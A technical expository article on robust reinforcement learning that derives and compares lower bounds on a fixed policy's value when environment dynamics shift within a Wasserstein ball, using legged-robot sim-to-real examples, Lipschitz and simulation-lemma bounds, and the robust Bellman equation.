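# Lower bounds on a policy's value when the environment's dynamics change by a bounded Wasserstein distance

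## Policies, transition kernels and the Wasserstein distance

Engineers usually train a walking robot's controller in a simulator and then run it on a physical machine. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts itself towards actions that bring more reward. No machine matches its simulator exactly, and the mismatch grows as joints wear. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning therefore look for lower bounds on how well the unchanged controller will perform if the physics changes by no more than a stated amount. They measure that change by a distance between probability distributions, often the Wasserstein distance.

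The loss can be large. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, trained a walking controller in simulation for the Go2, a four-legged robot. They then tied a spring between the foot and hip of one rear leg, which altered the calf joint, and ran the controller unchanged. When commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s for four seconds, the robot ended about 2 m from its target position along the line of travel. When commanded to walk sideways in one direction, it failed outright. The training had varied the robot's mass, its joint gains and the friction of the floor. Dao and Fern give no figures for the same trials without the spring, so part of the error may come from the ordinary gap between simulator and robot.

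In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) model wear directly instead of using a spring to imitate it, though only in simulation. They multiply each motor command by a health value between 0 and 1, so a joint with health 0.6 carries out 60% of the command. Over 1,840 patterns of damage on flat ground, a Go2 controller trained on healthy joints earned an average return of 12.37, while a controller that estimates each joint's health earned 36.07.

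Some controllers keep working as a robot wears, however. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran simulator-trained controllers on the quadruped ANYmal for more than three months without modifying them. The controllers kept working despite heavy use, configuration changes that added roughly 2 kg, and a new drive with a spring three times stiffer than the original. A good lower bound would help distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones before anyone runs the robot.

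### The decision process and its value

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, which for a walking robot includes the joint angles, the velocities and the pose of the body. The controller, or policy, picks an action a, such as a set of motor commands, with probability π(a|s). The step yields a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to a next state s'. The transition kernel P gives a probability distribution P(·|s,a) over next states for each state and action. In a deterministic simulator, each distribution puts all its probability on one state.

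The value of a policy from state s is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], where s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.99 and a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, its policy has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Splitting off the first reward turns the infinite sum into the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

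V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ E V(s') ], where s' follows P(·|s,a).

This version of the equation evaluates one fixed policy and involves no search for better actions.

Suppose the kernel changes from P to P' while the states, actions, rewards, discount factor and policy stay the same. The value V' in the perturbed environment solves the same equation with P' in place of P. The wear just described is a change of this kind. If h is the list of joint healths, then P'(·|s,a) is P(·|s,h⊙a), the training kernel applied to the weakened command (⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry). The change alters the probability of each next state. It also alters the value of each next state, because the robot has to keep walking with the same worn joint.

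The effects of a small change in the transition kernel compound quickly. Suppose a robot has two states, upright, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and fallen, which is permanent and gives 0. In training it never falls, so with γ = 0.99 its value when upright is 100. If it instead has a 1% chance of falling at each step, the Bellman equation becomes V' = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V', so V' is about 50.3, roughly half the original value.

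Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five parts of the interaction that can shift between training and use: the initial states, the observations, the way the policy's actions reach the environment, the transition dynamics and the rewards. They argue that robustness to one of these shifts does not establish robustness to the others. A bound on the effect of P' covers only changes in the dynamics. A weakened motor can count as a change in how actions reach the environment or as a change in the dynamics, and the formula above treats it as a change in the dynamics.

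### Couplings and the cost of moving probability

Saying that P' is close to P requires a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance builds one out of a distance d(x,y) between individual states. Picture the distribution μ as a heap of sand that someone has to rearrange into the distribution ν. A coupling is a plan for doing so. Formally, it is a joint distribution of a pair (X,Y) in which X on its own follows μ and Y on its own follows ν, so that the pair records where each grain starts and where it ends. The Wasserstein distance is the average move under the cheapest plan:

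W1(μ,ν) = minimum over couplings of E d(X,Y).

The maximum-displacement distance W∞ is a stricter variant of the Wasserstein distance that uses the longest movement of mass instead of the average. *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* (2025) defines it as the longest movement under a transport plan, minimized over all plans.

Two examples on a line show the difference between W1 and W∞. In both, μ puts all its probability at 0, so there is only one plan for moving it to ν. If ν puts all its probability at 0.1, the plan moves everything by 0.1, so W1 = 0.1 and W∞ = 0.1. If ν instead puts 90% of its probability at 0 and 10% at 1, the average move is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so W1 is still 0.1. But W∞ = 1, because some of the probability has to move from 0 to 1.

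W1 can therefore assign the same distance to a small shift that happens every time and a large jump that happens one time in ten. Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a reason to use it. A simulator may have a persistent bias, which should be small, and occasional large errors, which should be rare, and a limit on probability mass times distance allows for both. But for a robot, a joint angle that is always slightly off is a different hazard from a one-in-ten chance of landing somewhere quite different, and W1 alone cannot distinguish them.

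An average never exceeds a maximum, so W1 is never larger than W∞. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the same ordering by treating W∞ as the limit of a family of distances that starts with W1 and gives increasing weight to long moves. In general, W1 gives no upper bound on W∞. If the chance of the jump to 1 shrinks from 10% to 0.1%, W1 falls to 0.001 and W∞ stays at 1.

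### Duality

There is a second way to compute W1, and it is the one that connects the distance to value. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than L times d(x,y), and L is the smallest number for which this holds. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the theorem that

W1(μ,ν) = maximum of E f(X) − E f(Y) over all f with Lipschitz constant at most 1,

where X follows μ and Y follows ν. In words, W1 is the largest gap in averages that the two distributions can produce on any function that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. Rescaling gives the form that matters in practice: for a function with Lipschitz constant L, the two averages differ by at most L × W1.

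Duality can also be used to check a calculation of W1. Any coupling gives an upper bound on W1 and any function with Lipschitz constant 1 gives a lower bound, so if the two bounds are equal, both the coupling and the function are optimal (*Functional Analysis*, 2021). In an example adapted from *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018), a point starts at position 0. A simulator moves it by +c₁ or −c₁ and the real system moves it by +c₂ or −c₂, in each case with equal probability, where c₁ and c₂ are positive. Pairing right with right and left with left gives an average distance of |c₁ − c₂| between paired points. Pairing right with left is also a valid coupling, but gives an average distance of c₁ + c₂. The function f(x) = |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and its averages under the two distributions are c₁ and c₂, which also differ by |c₁ −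 c₂|. So W1 is exactly |c₁ − c₂|.

If the value function V has Lipschitz constant L, then by duality, replacing P by P' for a single step changes the expected value of the next state by at most L × W1. The Lipschitz bound extends this result to all steps.

### Why total variation and KL divergence say little here

Two other measures of difference are more common in statistics. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of μ from ν is the average, under μ, of the logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to ν's. It is infinite if some event has positive probability under μ but zero probability under ν. Neither measure depends on how far apart two outcomes are. In each row of the table, μ has all its probability at 0.

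| Distribution ν | W1 | W∞ | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | infinite |
| All at 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | infinite |
| 90% at 0, 10% at 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.105 |

The top two rows apply to two deterministic simulators that disagree about the next state. Total variation is at its maximum of 1 and KL divergence is infinite however small or large the disagreement is, so a bound built on total variation cannot reflect its size. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in a policy's return by a sum over steps, where each term is the range of the value function times the total variation distance. When that distance is 1, each term is the entire range. The paper also proves that two environments can have a total variation distance of 1 and still give every policy exactly the same value.

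Two kernels that are close in W1 can give the same policy very different values, whereas closeness in total variation keeps the values close for any policy if the rewards are bounded. *Approximations and Learning for Continuous State and Action MDPs* (2023), which studies replacing a continuous problem with a coarser one, states that a W1 bound on the kernels is generally not enough to bound the difference in long-run average cost for every policy, and that the policy must also be Lipschitz. For example, a robot whose foot lands 0.1 further along may step off a ledge, so a small W1 distance can lead to a total loss. Any lower bound that starts from W1 therefore needs either some smoothness or an explicit search for the worst case.

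### The question in exact form

Suppose that W1(P(·|s,a), P'(·|s,a)) ≤ δ for every state s and action a. The number δ is the kernel radius. The robust value at s is the lowest value V'(s) that the fixed policy can have under any kernel P' satisfying this condition. Any number at or below the robust value is a valid guarantee, and the closer it is to the robust value, the more useful it is.

The robust value can be computed exactly for the robot that is either upright or fallen. If the distance between the two states is 1 and δ = 0.01, a permitted kernel can shift at most 1% of the probability from upright to fallen at each step. The worst kernel shifts the full 1% and never lets a fallen robot get up, so the robust value when upright is 50.3, as computed earlier.

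The bound δ must hold for every state and every action, so a single bad state sets δ for the whole environment. With worn joints, δ has to cover the largest command in the least favourable posture, even if the policy never gives that command. Asadi and colleagues impose the same uniform condition when they measure the accuracy of a learned model, whereas Abdullah and colleagues limit only an average of the distance, which lets the dynamics change a great deal in a few situations.

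The value of δ is meaningful only once the distance d is fixed. A state mixes angles in radians with velocities in radians per second, so changing the units changes the distance. Dao and Fern rescale every measured quantity to run from −1 to 1 before they compare simulator with robot. This convention is reasonable, but a different scaling would change δ.

### A changed state and a corrupted reading

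A worn joint puts the robot in a different next state, and the policy sees that state correctly. It does not know that the joint has worn, but it knows where the leg is now and can act on it. A faulty sensor does something else: the leg is where it should be and the policy receives the wrong position. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, separate the two problems and give the Bellman equation for the faulty sensor. If ν(s) now denotes the reading that the policy receives in state s, then

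Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) [ r(s,a) + γ E Ṽ(s') ], where s' follows P(·|s,a).

Corrupting the input to π doesn't change the kernel P, so for a fixed pattern of errors it amounts to running a different policy in the same environment. A worn joint instead changes the transition kernel while the policy stays the same.

A policy can withstand corrupted readings but not changed dynamics. In a three-state example from the same paper, an adversary who swaps the readings reduces an otherwise optimal policy's reward to zero, while a policy that picks its actions at random loses nothing because it doesn't use the readings. Ignoring the readings doesn't protect a policy against changed dynamics, however. The upright robot had no choices to get wrong and still lost half its value. Corrupted readings also leave the true state only partly observable, as Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) stress in *On Minimizing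 Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, so a good policy may have to estimate which state it is probably in. The benchmark *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) has separate modules for disrupting observations and the environment.

The two are easy to confuse because one way of bounding the robust value also changes states. It replaces each next state s' with the worst state in the state-perturbation set U_ε(s'), which contains the states within a distance ε of s'. This is still a change in the dynamics, because the robot is actually in the worse state and the policy observes that state. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses ε for both the radius of this set and the Wasserstein radius of the kernels. Here δ is the Wasserstein radius, which limits how far probability moves on average, while ε limits how far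 any single next state can move. The 10% jump from 0 to 1 fits within δ = 0.1, but the state-perturbation set around 0 includes 1 only if ε is at least 1.

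## The bound from a Lipschitz value function

A bound based on smoothness needs only one fact about the policy, the Lipschitz constant L of its value function in the training environment. By duality, changing the dynamics for a single step lowers the value by at most Lδ. In the perturbed environment, the dynamics are different at every step, so a bound on V' has to add up the losses.

### Adding up the steps

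Write PV(s) for the average value of the next state when the policy acts in state s of the training environment. Write P'V(s) for the same average when the next state comes from the perturbed kernel. If r(s) is the policy's expected reward in state s, the two Bellman equations are

V = r + γPV and V' = r + γP'V'.

Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward and leaves V' − V = γP'V' − γPV. Adding and subtracting γP'V then gives

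V' − V = γ(P' − P)V + γP'(V' − V).

The term γ(P' − P)V is the effect of changing the dynamics for one step only, so the next state comes from P' but keeps its value from training. The term γP'(V' − V) is the original difference one step later, averaged over the next states in the perturbed environment.

Duality gives (P' − P)V(s) ≥ −Lδ at every state, and averaging over the policy's actions does not affect this. Now let m be the lowest value that V' − V takes at any state, which is finite if the rewards are bounded. The right-hand side of the equation is at least −γLδ + γm everywhere, so m itself satisfies m ≥ −γLδ + γm. Solving for m gives the bound:

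V'(s) ≥ V(s) − γLδ/(1 − γ) for every state s.

With γ = 0.99, the total loss is at most 99 times the one-step loss Lδ.

Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024) prove this inequality in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity* as a step toward a larger theorem. They work with costs instead of rewards, and their policy is the optimal one for an approximate model, but this step uses only the policy's Bellman equation in each model, so it holds for any fixed policy. Their theorem bounds a different loss, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the true environment. Its proof applies the argument twice, once to the policy's value and once to the best achievable value, which doubles the bound to 2γLδ/(1 − γ).

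The derivation uses the Lipschitz constant of V but not that of V', so the perturbed kernel can have jumps as long as it stays within δ of the training kernel. Adding and subtracting γPV' instead of γP'V would have produced the term γ(P' − P)V'. Bounding that term requires the Lipschitz constant of V', which nobody can compute before seeing the perturbed environment. Zhou and colleagues note that a bound based on the approximate model's value suits cases where the model is smooth but the system is not. They also give a version that uses only the optimal value in the true environment, but it replaces the factor 1/(1 − γ) with 1/(1 − γ)², which is a hundred times larger at γ = 0.99.

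Lδ can overstate the one-step loss. If a robot walks down a wide corridor and a perturbation shifts it 10 cm sideways at each step, its value may barely change, but Lδ bounds the loss as if the shift were in the most harmful direction. Zhou and colleagues therefore also state their bounds using the largest actual gap between the averages of V under the two kernels, which is never more than Lδ.

### A case where the bound is exact

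Take a point on the line between −1 and 1. A controller pulls it towards 0, so that from s the next state is 0.9s. The reward is −|s| and γ = 0.9. Starting from s, the point is at 0.9^t s after t steps, so

V(s) = −|s| (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = −|s|/0.19.

The Lipschitz constant is L = 1/0.19 = 5.26.

In the perturbed environment, a constant push moves the next state to 0.9s + 0.1. Both kernels are deterministic, and their next states always differ by 0.1, so δ = 0.1. The bound allows a loss of 0.9 × 5.26 × 0.1/0.1 = 4.74.

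From s = 0, the value in training is 0, because the point never moves. In the perturbed environment it drifts through 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 towards 1, and is at 1 − 0.9^t after t steps. Its value is

V'(0) = −(1/0.1 − 1/0.19) = −4.74,

which is exactly the bound. The same calculation works for any γ below 1 and any pull κ between 0 and 1 in place of 0.9. No smaller multiple of γLδ/(1 − γ) can therefore be a valid bound if γ, L and δ are all that is known.

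When the point starts at s = −1, the push instead helps at first by carrying it towards 0, and only later drives it too far to the right. The value falls from −5.26 to −5.28, while the bound guarantees only −10. The bound is loose for this push because it has to hold for every kernel within δ, including the one that pushes the point 0.1 to the left. That push would keep the point at −1 forever, with a value of exactly −10. In this example the bound equals the robust value at every state.

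### Counting only the states that the policy visits

The equation for V' − V has V' − V on its right-hand side too. Substituting the equation into itself again and again turns it into a sum over time:

V'(s) − V(s) = γ E[ g(s₀) + γ g(s₁) + γ² g(s₂) + … ], where g = (P' − P)V.

Here s₀ = s, and s₁, s₂, … are the states the policy visits in the perturbed environment. The identity is exact and holds without any smoothness assumption. For the point that starts at −1, g is positive for the first seven steps and then negative, and the gains and losses almost cancel.

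Applying duality to each term gives a bound that depends on the distance between the kernels only where the policy goes:

V'(s) ≥ V(s) − γL/(1 − γ) × (average of W1 over the visited states and actions),

where the average gives step t the weight (1 − γ)γ^t. Unlike the uniform δ, this average ignores commands that the policy never gives on the damaged robot.

The robot that is either upright or fallen shows how loose the uniform bound can be. Its values are 100 and 0 and the states are a distance 1 apart, so L = 100. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of falling at each step, the uniform bound allows a loss of 0.99 × 100 × 0.01/0.01 = 99, which leaves a guaranteed value of 1. The true value is about 50.3. The bound is loose because it includes a loss from a possible fall at every step, even after the robot has fallen. In the identity, a fallen robot contributes nothing, because it stays down under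 both kernels. The chance that the robot is still upright after t steps is 0.99^t, so the identity gives the exact loss, 0.99 × (1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801² + …) ≈ 49.7.

However, these visits occur in the perturbed environment, so we can't sample them before running the policy there. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, prove the identity for any pair of environments, with the visits taken from one and the value function from the other. We can therefore average over visits in the training environment instead, but we must then replace V with V'. With a Wasserstein distance, this again requires the unknown Lipschitz constant of V'.

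With total variation, the bound depends on V' only through its range, which bounded rewards limit. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) uses this to bound the regret of a policy trained inside a learned model by the model's total-variation error, averaged over states visited inside that model. The method then collects more data in the environments where it estimates that error to be largest. The bound does not automatically hold if the error is averaged over a fixed dataset instead, since the policy may visit states that the dataset lacks.

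### A finite number of steps

Zhu and colleagues give a version for tasks that last H steps without discounting. Their setting is an agent that consults a learned model of the world before it acts, so the learned model plays the part of the training environment and the real world that of the perturbed one. If the rewards agree, the policy's total rewards in the two differ by at most

E[ L₁ W1(P,P') at step 0 + L₂ W1(P,P') at step 1 + … + L_H W1(P,P') at step H − 1 ].

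The expectation is over the states and actions that occur in the real world. L_t is the Lipschitz constant of the expected reward from step t onwards in the learned model. No reward remains after the last step, so L_H = 0. An error in the predicted reward adds its average size at each step.

They use such a bound to decide when to trust the model. When the model predicts a gain from replacing one policy with another, each policy's predicted reward may be wrong by as much as its error bound, so the gain is certain only if it exceeds the sum of the two bounds. Their main theorems use total variation. They also give a Wasserstein version, for which they describe the Lipschitz assumption as indispensable.

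How the loss grows with H depends on whether the dynamics bring nearby states together or drive them apart. Let L_r be the Lipschitz constant of the reward, and suppose that one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L_P. Then L_t ≤ L_r + L_P L_{t+1}, and working backwards from the last step gives L_t ≤ L_r(1 + L_P + … + L_P^(H−1−t)). If L_P is below 1, the constants never exceed L_r/(1 − L_P), and the bound on the loss grows in proportion to H. If L_P = 1, the bound on the loss is δL_r H(H − 1)/2. If L_P = 1.2 and H = 100, the finite horizon keeps every constant finite, but the bound on L₁ is about 345 million times L_r, which can make the guarantee useless.

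### The simulation lemma for total variation

The older and better-known result of this kind uses total variation. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 as the simulation lemma, in work on efficient exploration. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the total variation distance between the kernels is at most τ at every state and action, then for a fixed policy

V' ≥ V − γτ/(1 − γ)².

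The proof uses the same split of V' − V. Changing the kernel for one step changes the average of V by at most τ times the range of V, and that range is at most 1/(1 − γ).

The simulation lemma is the Wasserstein bound with a particular choice of distance, in which any two different states are 1 apart. W1 is then the amount of probability that has to move, which equals total variation, and the Lipschitz constant of V equals V's range. Every bounded function is Lipschitz under this distance between states, so the lemma needs no smoothness assumption.

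In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) show that the lemma also overcounts. Its usual proof lets the mismatch between the two state distributions grow by τ at every step, so that after enough steps more than all of the probability is in the wrong place. They track the probability that the two distributions share instead. At each step at least a fraction 1 − τ of the shared probability stays shared, so at least (1 − τ)^t of it remains after t steps. Summing over time gives

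V' ≥ V − [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − τ)) ].

The original lemma is the linear approximation to this formula for small τ. Lobel and Parr use a pair of two-state environments to prove that their formula cannot be improved. When the two environments have the same rewards, they match the example of the upright and fallen robot. Lobel and Parr interpret the transition error as a reduction in the discount factor, so a 1% chance of falling reduces a discount factor of 0.99 to 0.9801.

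The table compares the bounds on the loss. In the first row the rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, but adding 1 to every reward leaves the differences in value unchanged.

| Example | Actual loss | Wasserstein bound | Simulation lemma | Tight simulation lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point pushed by 0.1, from s = 0, γ = 0.9 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 90 | 9 |
| Robot with a 1% chance of falling, γ = 0.99 | 49.7 | 99 | 99 | 49.7 |
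| Robot with a 0.1% chance of falling, γ = 0.99 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.0 |

For the pushed point, the two kernels always give different next states, so τ = 1. The original lemma bounds the loss by 90, although every value in this environment lies between −10 and 0. The tight form bounds it by 9, the loss if every reward after the first is the worst possible. Neither bound would change if the push were 0.001 instead of 0.1, whereas the Wasserstein bound would shrink to 0.047.

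The robot's two states are a distance 1 apart, so the Wasserstein bound equals the original lemma's bound and has the same flaw. The flaw hardly matters when the chance of falling is 0.1%, but it doubles the estimated loss when the chance is 1%. The Wasserstein bound is therefore most useful when the kernels differ by many small displacements, and the tight total-variation bound is most useful when they differ by rare large ones.

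### What determines L

The bound's reliability depends on the value used for L. One can estimate L by comparing the values of many pairs of states, but each pair only shows that L is at least as large as the slope between the two states. An estimate from samples can therefore be too low, which would make the lower bound on the policy's value too high.

An upper limit on L has to come from the structure of the problem, and it requires two constants for the closed loop (the environment with the policy in control). L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's expected reward r(s). L_P is the smallest number such that, for any states x and y, the distributions of the next state are at most L_P d(x,y) apart in W1. If L_P = 0.9, the next-state distributions are at least 10% closer together than x and y were.

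Consider first the value of a policy over n steps, and let K_n be its Lipschitz constant. For n = 1 the value is the reward, so K₁ ≤ L_r. Adding a step at the beginning gives

K_{n+1} ≤ L_r + γL_P K_n,

because the rewards from x and y differ by at most L_r d(x,y), and by duality the average values of their next states differ by at most K_n L_P d(x,y). Repeating this gives K_n ≤ L_r(1 + γL_P + … + (γL_P)^(n−1)). If γL_P is below 1, the sum converges as n grows, and

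L ≤ L_r/(1 − γL_P).

The point on the line has L_r = 1 and L_P = 0.9, so the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, the exact value. The two-state robot in training has L_r = 1 and L_P = 1, which gives 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, also exact.

Papers in this literature often require γL_P to be below 1. Zhou and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a Wasserstein regular decision process, with L_P measured for a fixed action. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (Saleh, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2022) requires it to bound how far the distribution of visited states can move when the policy changes but the kernel stays fixed.

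The policy affects both constants. Suppose that it is deterministic with Lipschitz constant K, so that a change of d in the state changes the action by at most Kd. Let the reward have Lipschitz constant r_s in the state and r_a in the action, and let the kernel have p_s and p_a. A change in the state then acts directly and also through the action, so

L_r ≤ r_s + K r_a and L_P ≤ p_s + K p_a.

The same formulas hold for a stochastic policy if K measures how fast the distribution of actions changes with the state, in W1. A controller that reacts sharply to small changes in posture has a large K, which can push γL_P above 1 even if the robot moves smoothly.

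These sums can greatly overstate the closed-loop constants, because they ignore the direction in which the policy acts. For example, a point with next state 1.2s + a drifts away from 0 by itself. A controller that applies a = −0.3s makes the closed-loop next state 0.9s, so L_P = 0.9. The sum gives 1.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5, and with γ = 0.9 the condition appears to fail. Stabilising controllers work by cancelling the system's drift, so anyone applying the bound to one should measure L_P with the controller running.

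Optimal policies are a partial exception, because the Lipschitz bound on the optimal value holds whatever the optimal policy looks like. The optimal value is the maximum over actions of r(s,a) + γ times the expected optimal value of the next state. A maximum of functions that each have Lipschitz constant c has a Lipschitz constant of at most c, so the optimal value has Lipschitz constant L* ≤ r_s/(1 − γp_s). Zhou and colleagues stress that the optimal policy can even be discontinuous, as when a robot switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right.

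A trained policy gets most of this benefit if its value in training is within η of the optimum at every state. Replacing V with the optimal value changes the one-step loss by at most η, so the total loss is at most γ(L*δ + η)/(1 − γ). But this bound multiplies η by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, so the policy has to be very close to optimal at every state. The condition on γp_s also fails for the drifting point, where p_s = 1.2 before the controller acts.

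### When small differences grow

Without the controller, the drifting point's next state is 1.2s. If the reward is −min(|s|, 1), the penalty stops growing once the point is a distance 1 from 0. This crudely models losing balance, where 0 is perfectly upright and anything beyond 1 is fallen. With γ = 0.9, γL_P is 1.08, so the sum in the formula for L diverges.

The value itself is still finite, since no penalty exceeds 1. To find its shape, start the point at |s| = 1.2^(−N), from where it takes exactly N steps to reach 1. Until then the discounted penalty grows by a factor of 1.08 at each step, and from then on it shrinks by a factor of 0.9. Adding both parts gives

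V(s) = −(22.5 × 0.9^N − 12.5 |s|).

0.9^N equals |s|^0.58, where the exponent is ln(1/0.9)/ln(1.2). Near 0, |s|^0.58 is much larger than |s|, so the value behaves like −|s|^0.58 up to a constant factor. It gets steeper without limit as s approaches 0, so no finite L exists. Starting at 0.0105 instead of 0 lowers the value by 1.48, or 142 per unit of distance, and starting at 0.00098 lowers it by 0.40, or 407 per unit.

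A weaker bound survives. Two starting points x and y lead to penalties that differ at step t by at most 1.2^t |x − y|, and never by more than 1. Adding these differences gives |V(x) − V(y)| ≤ 22.5 |x − y|^0.58. The average of a power below 1 is at most that power of the average, so changing one step costs at most 22.5 δ^0.58. The sum over all steps works as before and gives

V' ≥ V − 202.5 δ^0.58.

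For δ = 0.001, the bound allows a loss of about 3.7 out of a possible 10. A steady push of 0.001 per step from s = 0 reduces the value by 0.94. With the controller in place, the same push reduces it by 0.047, a twentieth as much.

In general the exponent is ln(1/γ)/ln(L_P), which depends heavily on the discount factor. For L_P = 1.2, it falls from 0.58 at γ = 0.9 to 0.055 at γ = 0.99. Halving the one-step bound requires a δ about 3.3 times smaller in the first case and nearly 300,000 times smaller in the second. When γ is near 1, a tiny disturbance lowers the value almost as much as a large one, because both end in a fall and the tiny one only delays it. At the borderline γL_P = 1, the value behaves like −|s| log(1/|s|) near 0, so L is still infinite.

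### Contact, falls and the proposed relaxations

A walking robot runs into these problems at particular places in its state space, such as the boundary between postures from which the controller recovers and postures from which the robot falls. If two robots start very close together on opposite sides of this boundary, their states move further apart at each step until one robot is walking and the other is on the ground. The value function can have unbounded slope near such a boundary, as in the drifting-point example, even if the controller is stable everywhere else.

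Contact can be worse, because it may separate two nearby states in a single step. A foot that just clears the edge of a stair carries on, while one a millimetre lower catches it. Saleh and colleagues name grazing contacts as a known case in which the transition dynamics are discontinuous and the Lipschitz constants may not exist. They report that this has not been a substantial limitation in practice, partly because their algorithm compares actions a finite distance apart, and the slope between such actions is finite. That is a reasonable defence of a training method, but it does not justify a lower bound, which has to hold for every pair of states, including those on either side of the edge.

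A bound can allow for jumps in the value function, but they loosen it considerably. If |V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L d(x,y) + J for all states, the same derivation gives a loss of at most γ(Lδ + J)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a jump of J = 1 contributes 99 of a possible 100. Averaging over visited states helps, because J then counts only at steps where the policy comes close to an edge. Randomness in the training environment can also help. If the height of the foot varies uniformly over a range of 2 cm, raising its average height by 1 mm changes the chance of catching the edge by at most 5 percentage points, so L_P is finite, although it may be large.

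Unstable motion leaves more room for improvement, because γL_P < 1 is sufficient for a finite L but not necessary. Between footfalls a walking robot topples like an inverted pendulum and small differences grow, but the next foot placement corrects them. The one-step constant L_P may then exceed 1 even though differences shrink over a whole stride. Let Λ_t be the factor by which t steps together can multiply the distance between two states, with Λ₀ = 1. Comparing the rewards at each step separately gives

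L ≤ L_r (1 + γΛ₁ + γ²Λ₂ + …).

This bound is never worse than the earlier formula, because Λ_t ≤ L_P^t, and it can be much better. Suppose the next position is half the current position plus twice the velocity, and the next velocity is half the current velocity. If the distance between states is the sum of the absolute differences in position and velocity, then L_P = Λ₁ = 2.5. With γ = 0.9, γL_P = 2.25, so the earlier formula's condition γL_P < 1 fails. However, Λ_t = 0.5^t (1 + 4t), which is below 1 from t = 5 onward, and the sum gives L ≤ 7.8 L_r.

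Another remedy is to change the distance. In the same example, if a difference in velocity counts ten times as much as before, L_P falls to 0.7 and the original formula gives L ≤ 2.7 L_r. But errors in velocity then also count ten times as much in δ, so whether the product Lδ decreases depends on whether the perturbation mainly affects positions or velocities.

Saleh and colleagues propose a similar relaxation for their comparison of two policies. They replace the single constant with the factor by which the gap between the two state distributions actually grows at each step, and require the accumulated gap to stay below a fixed limit at all times. A few large factors early on do not violate this condition, but a constant factor above 1 does.

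The proposal requires only that the factors be below 1 from some step onwards, but they must also stay below a fixed number less than 1. With factors of 1 − 1/t² from the second step on, no gap ever shrinks by more than half, so if each step adds a gap of similar size, the total grows without limit. The condition also ignores discounting, so it rules out a constant factor of 1.05, which γL_P < 1 permits at γ = 0.9.

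## The worst case over a Wasserstein ball

The Lipschitz bound uses only the steepest slope of the value function, so it overstates the loss when that slope is irrelevant and fails when the slope is infinite. The alternative is to search the permitted kernels for the worst one and compute the policy's value under it. This requires no smoothness assumption and, if the search succeeds, gives the exact robust value. The search is feasible only because the set of permitted kernels has a special structure.

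### The robust Bellman equation

For each state s and action a, let B(s,a) be the Wasserstein ball of radius δ around P(·|s,a), which is the set of all next-state distributions Q with W1(Q, P(·|s,a)) ≤ δ. A permitted kernel takes one distribution from each ball, and the choice for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other. Researchers call this property (s,a)-rectangularity because the set of kernels is a product of balls, just as a rectangle is a product of intervals.

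Imagine an adversary who knows the policy and picks the kernel that hurts it most. Because of the product structure, the adversary can solve the problem one step at a time. The robust value V_R satisfies

V_R(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ min E V_R(s') ], where s' is drawn from Q and the minimum is over all Q in B(s,a).

*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) proves the version for a finite number of steps, with continuous rewards and closed, bounded sets of states and actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats the discounted version with finitely many states. It points out that the equation describes an ordinary decision process in which the adversary acts. In each state the adversary chooses the next-state distributions, and its reward is the negative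 of the policy's.

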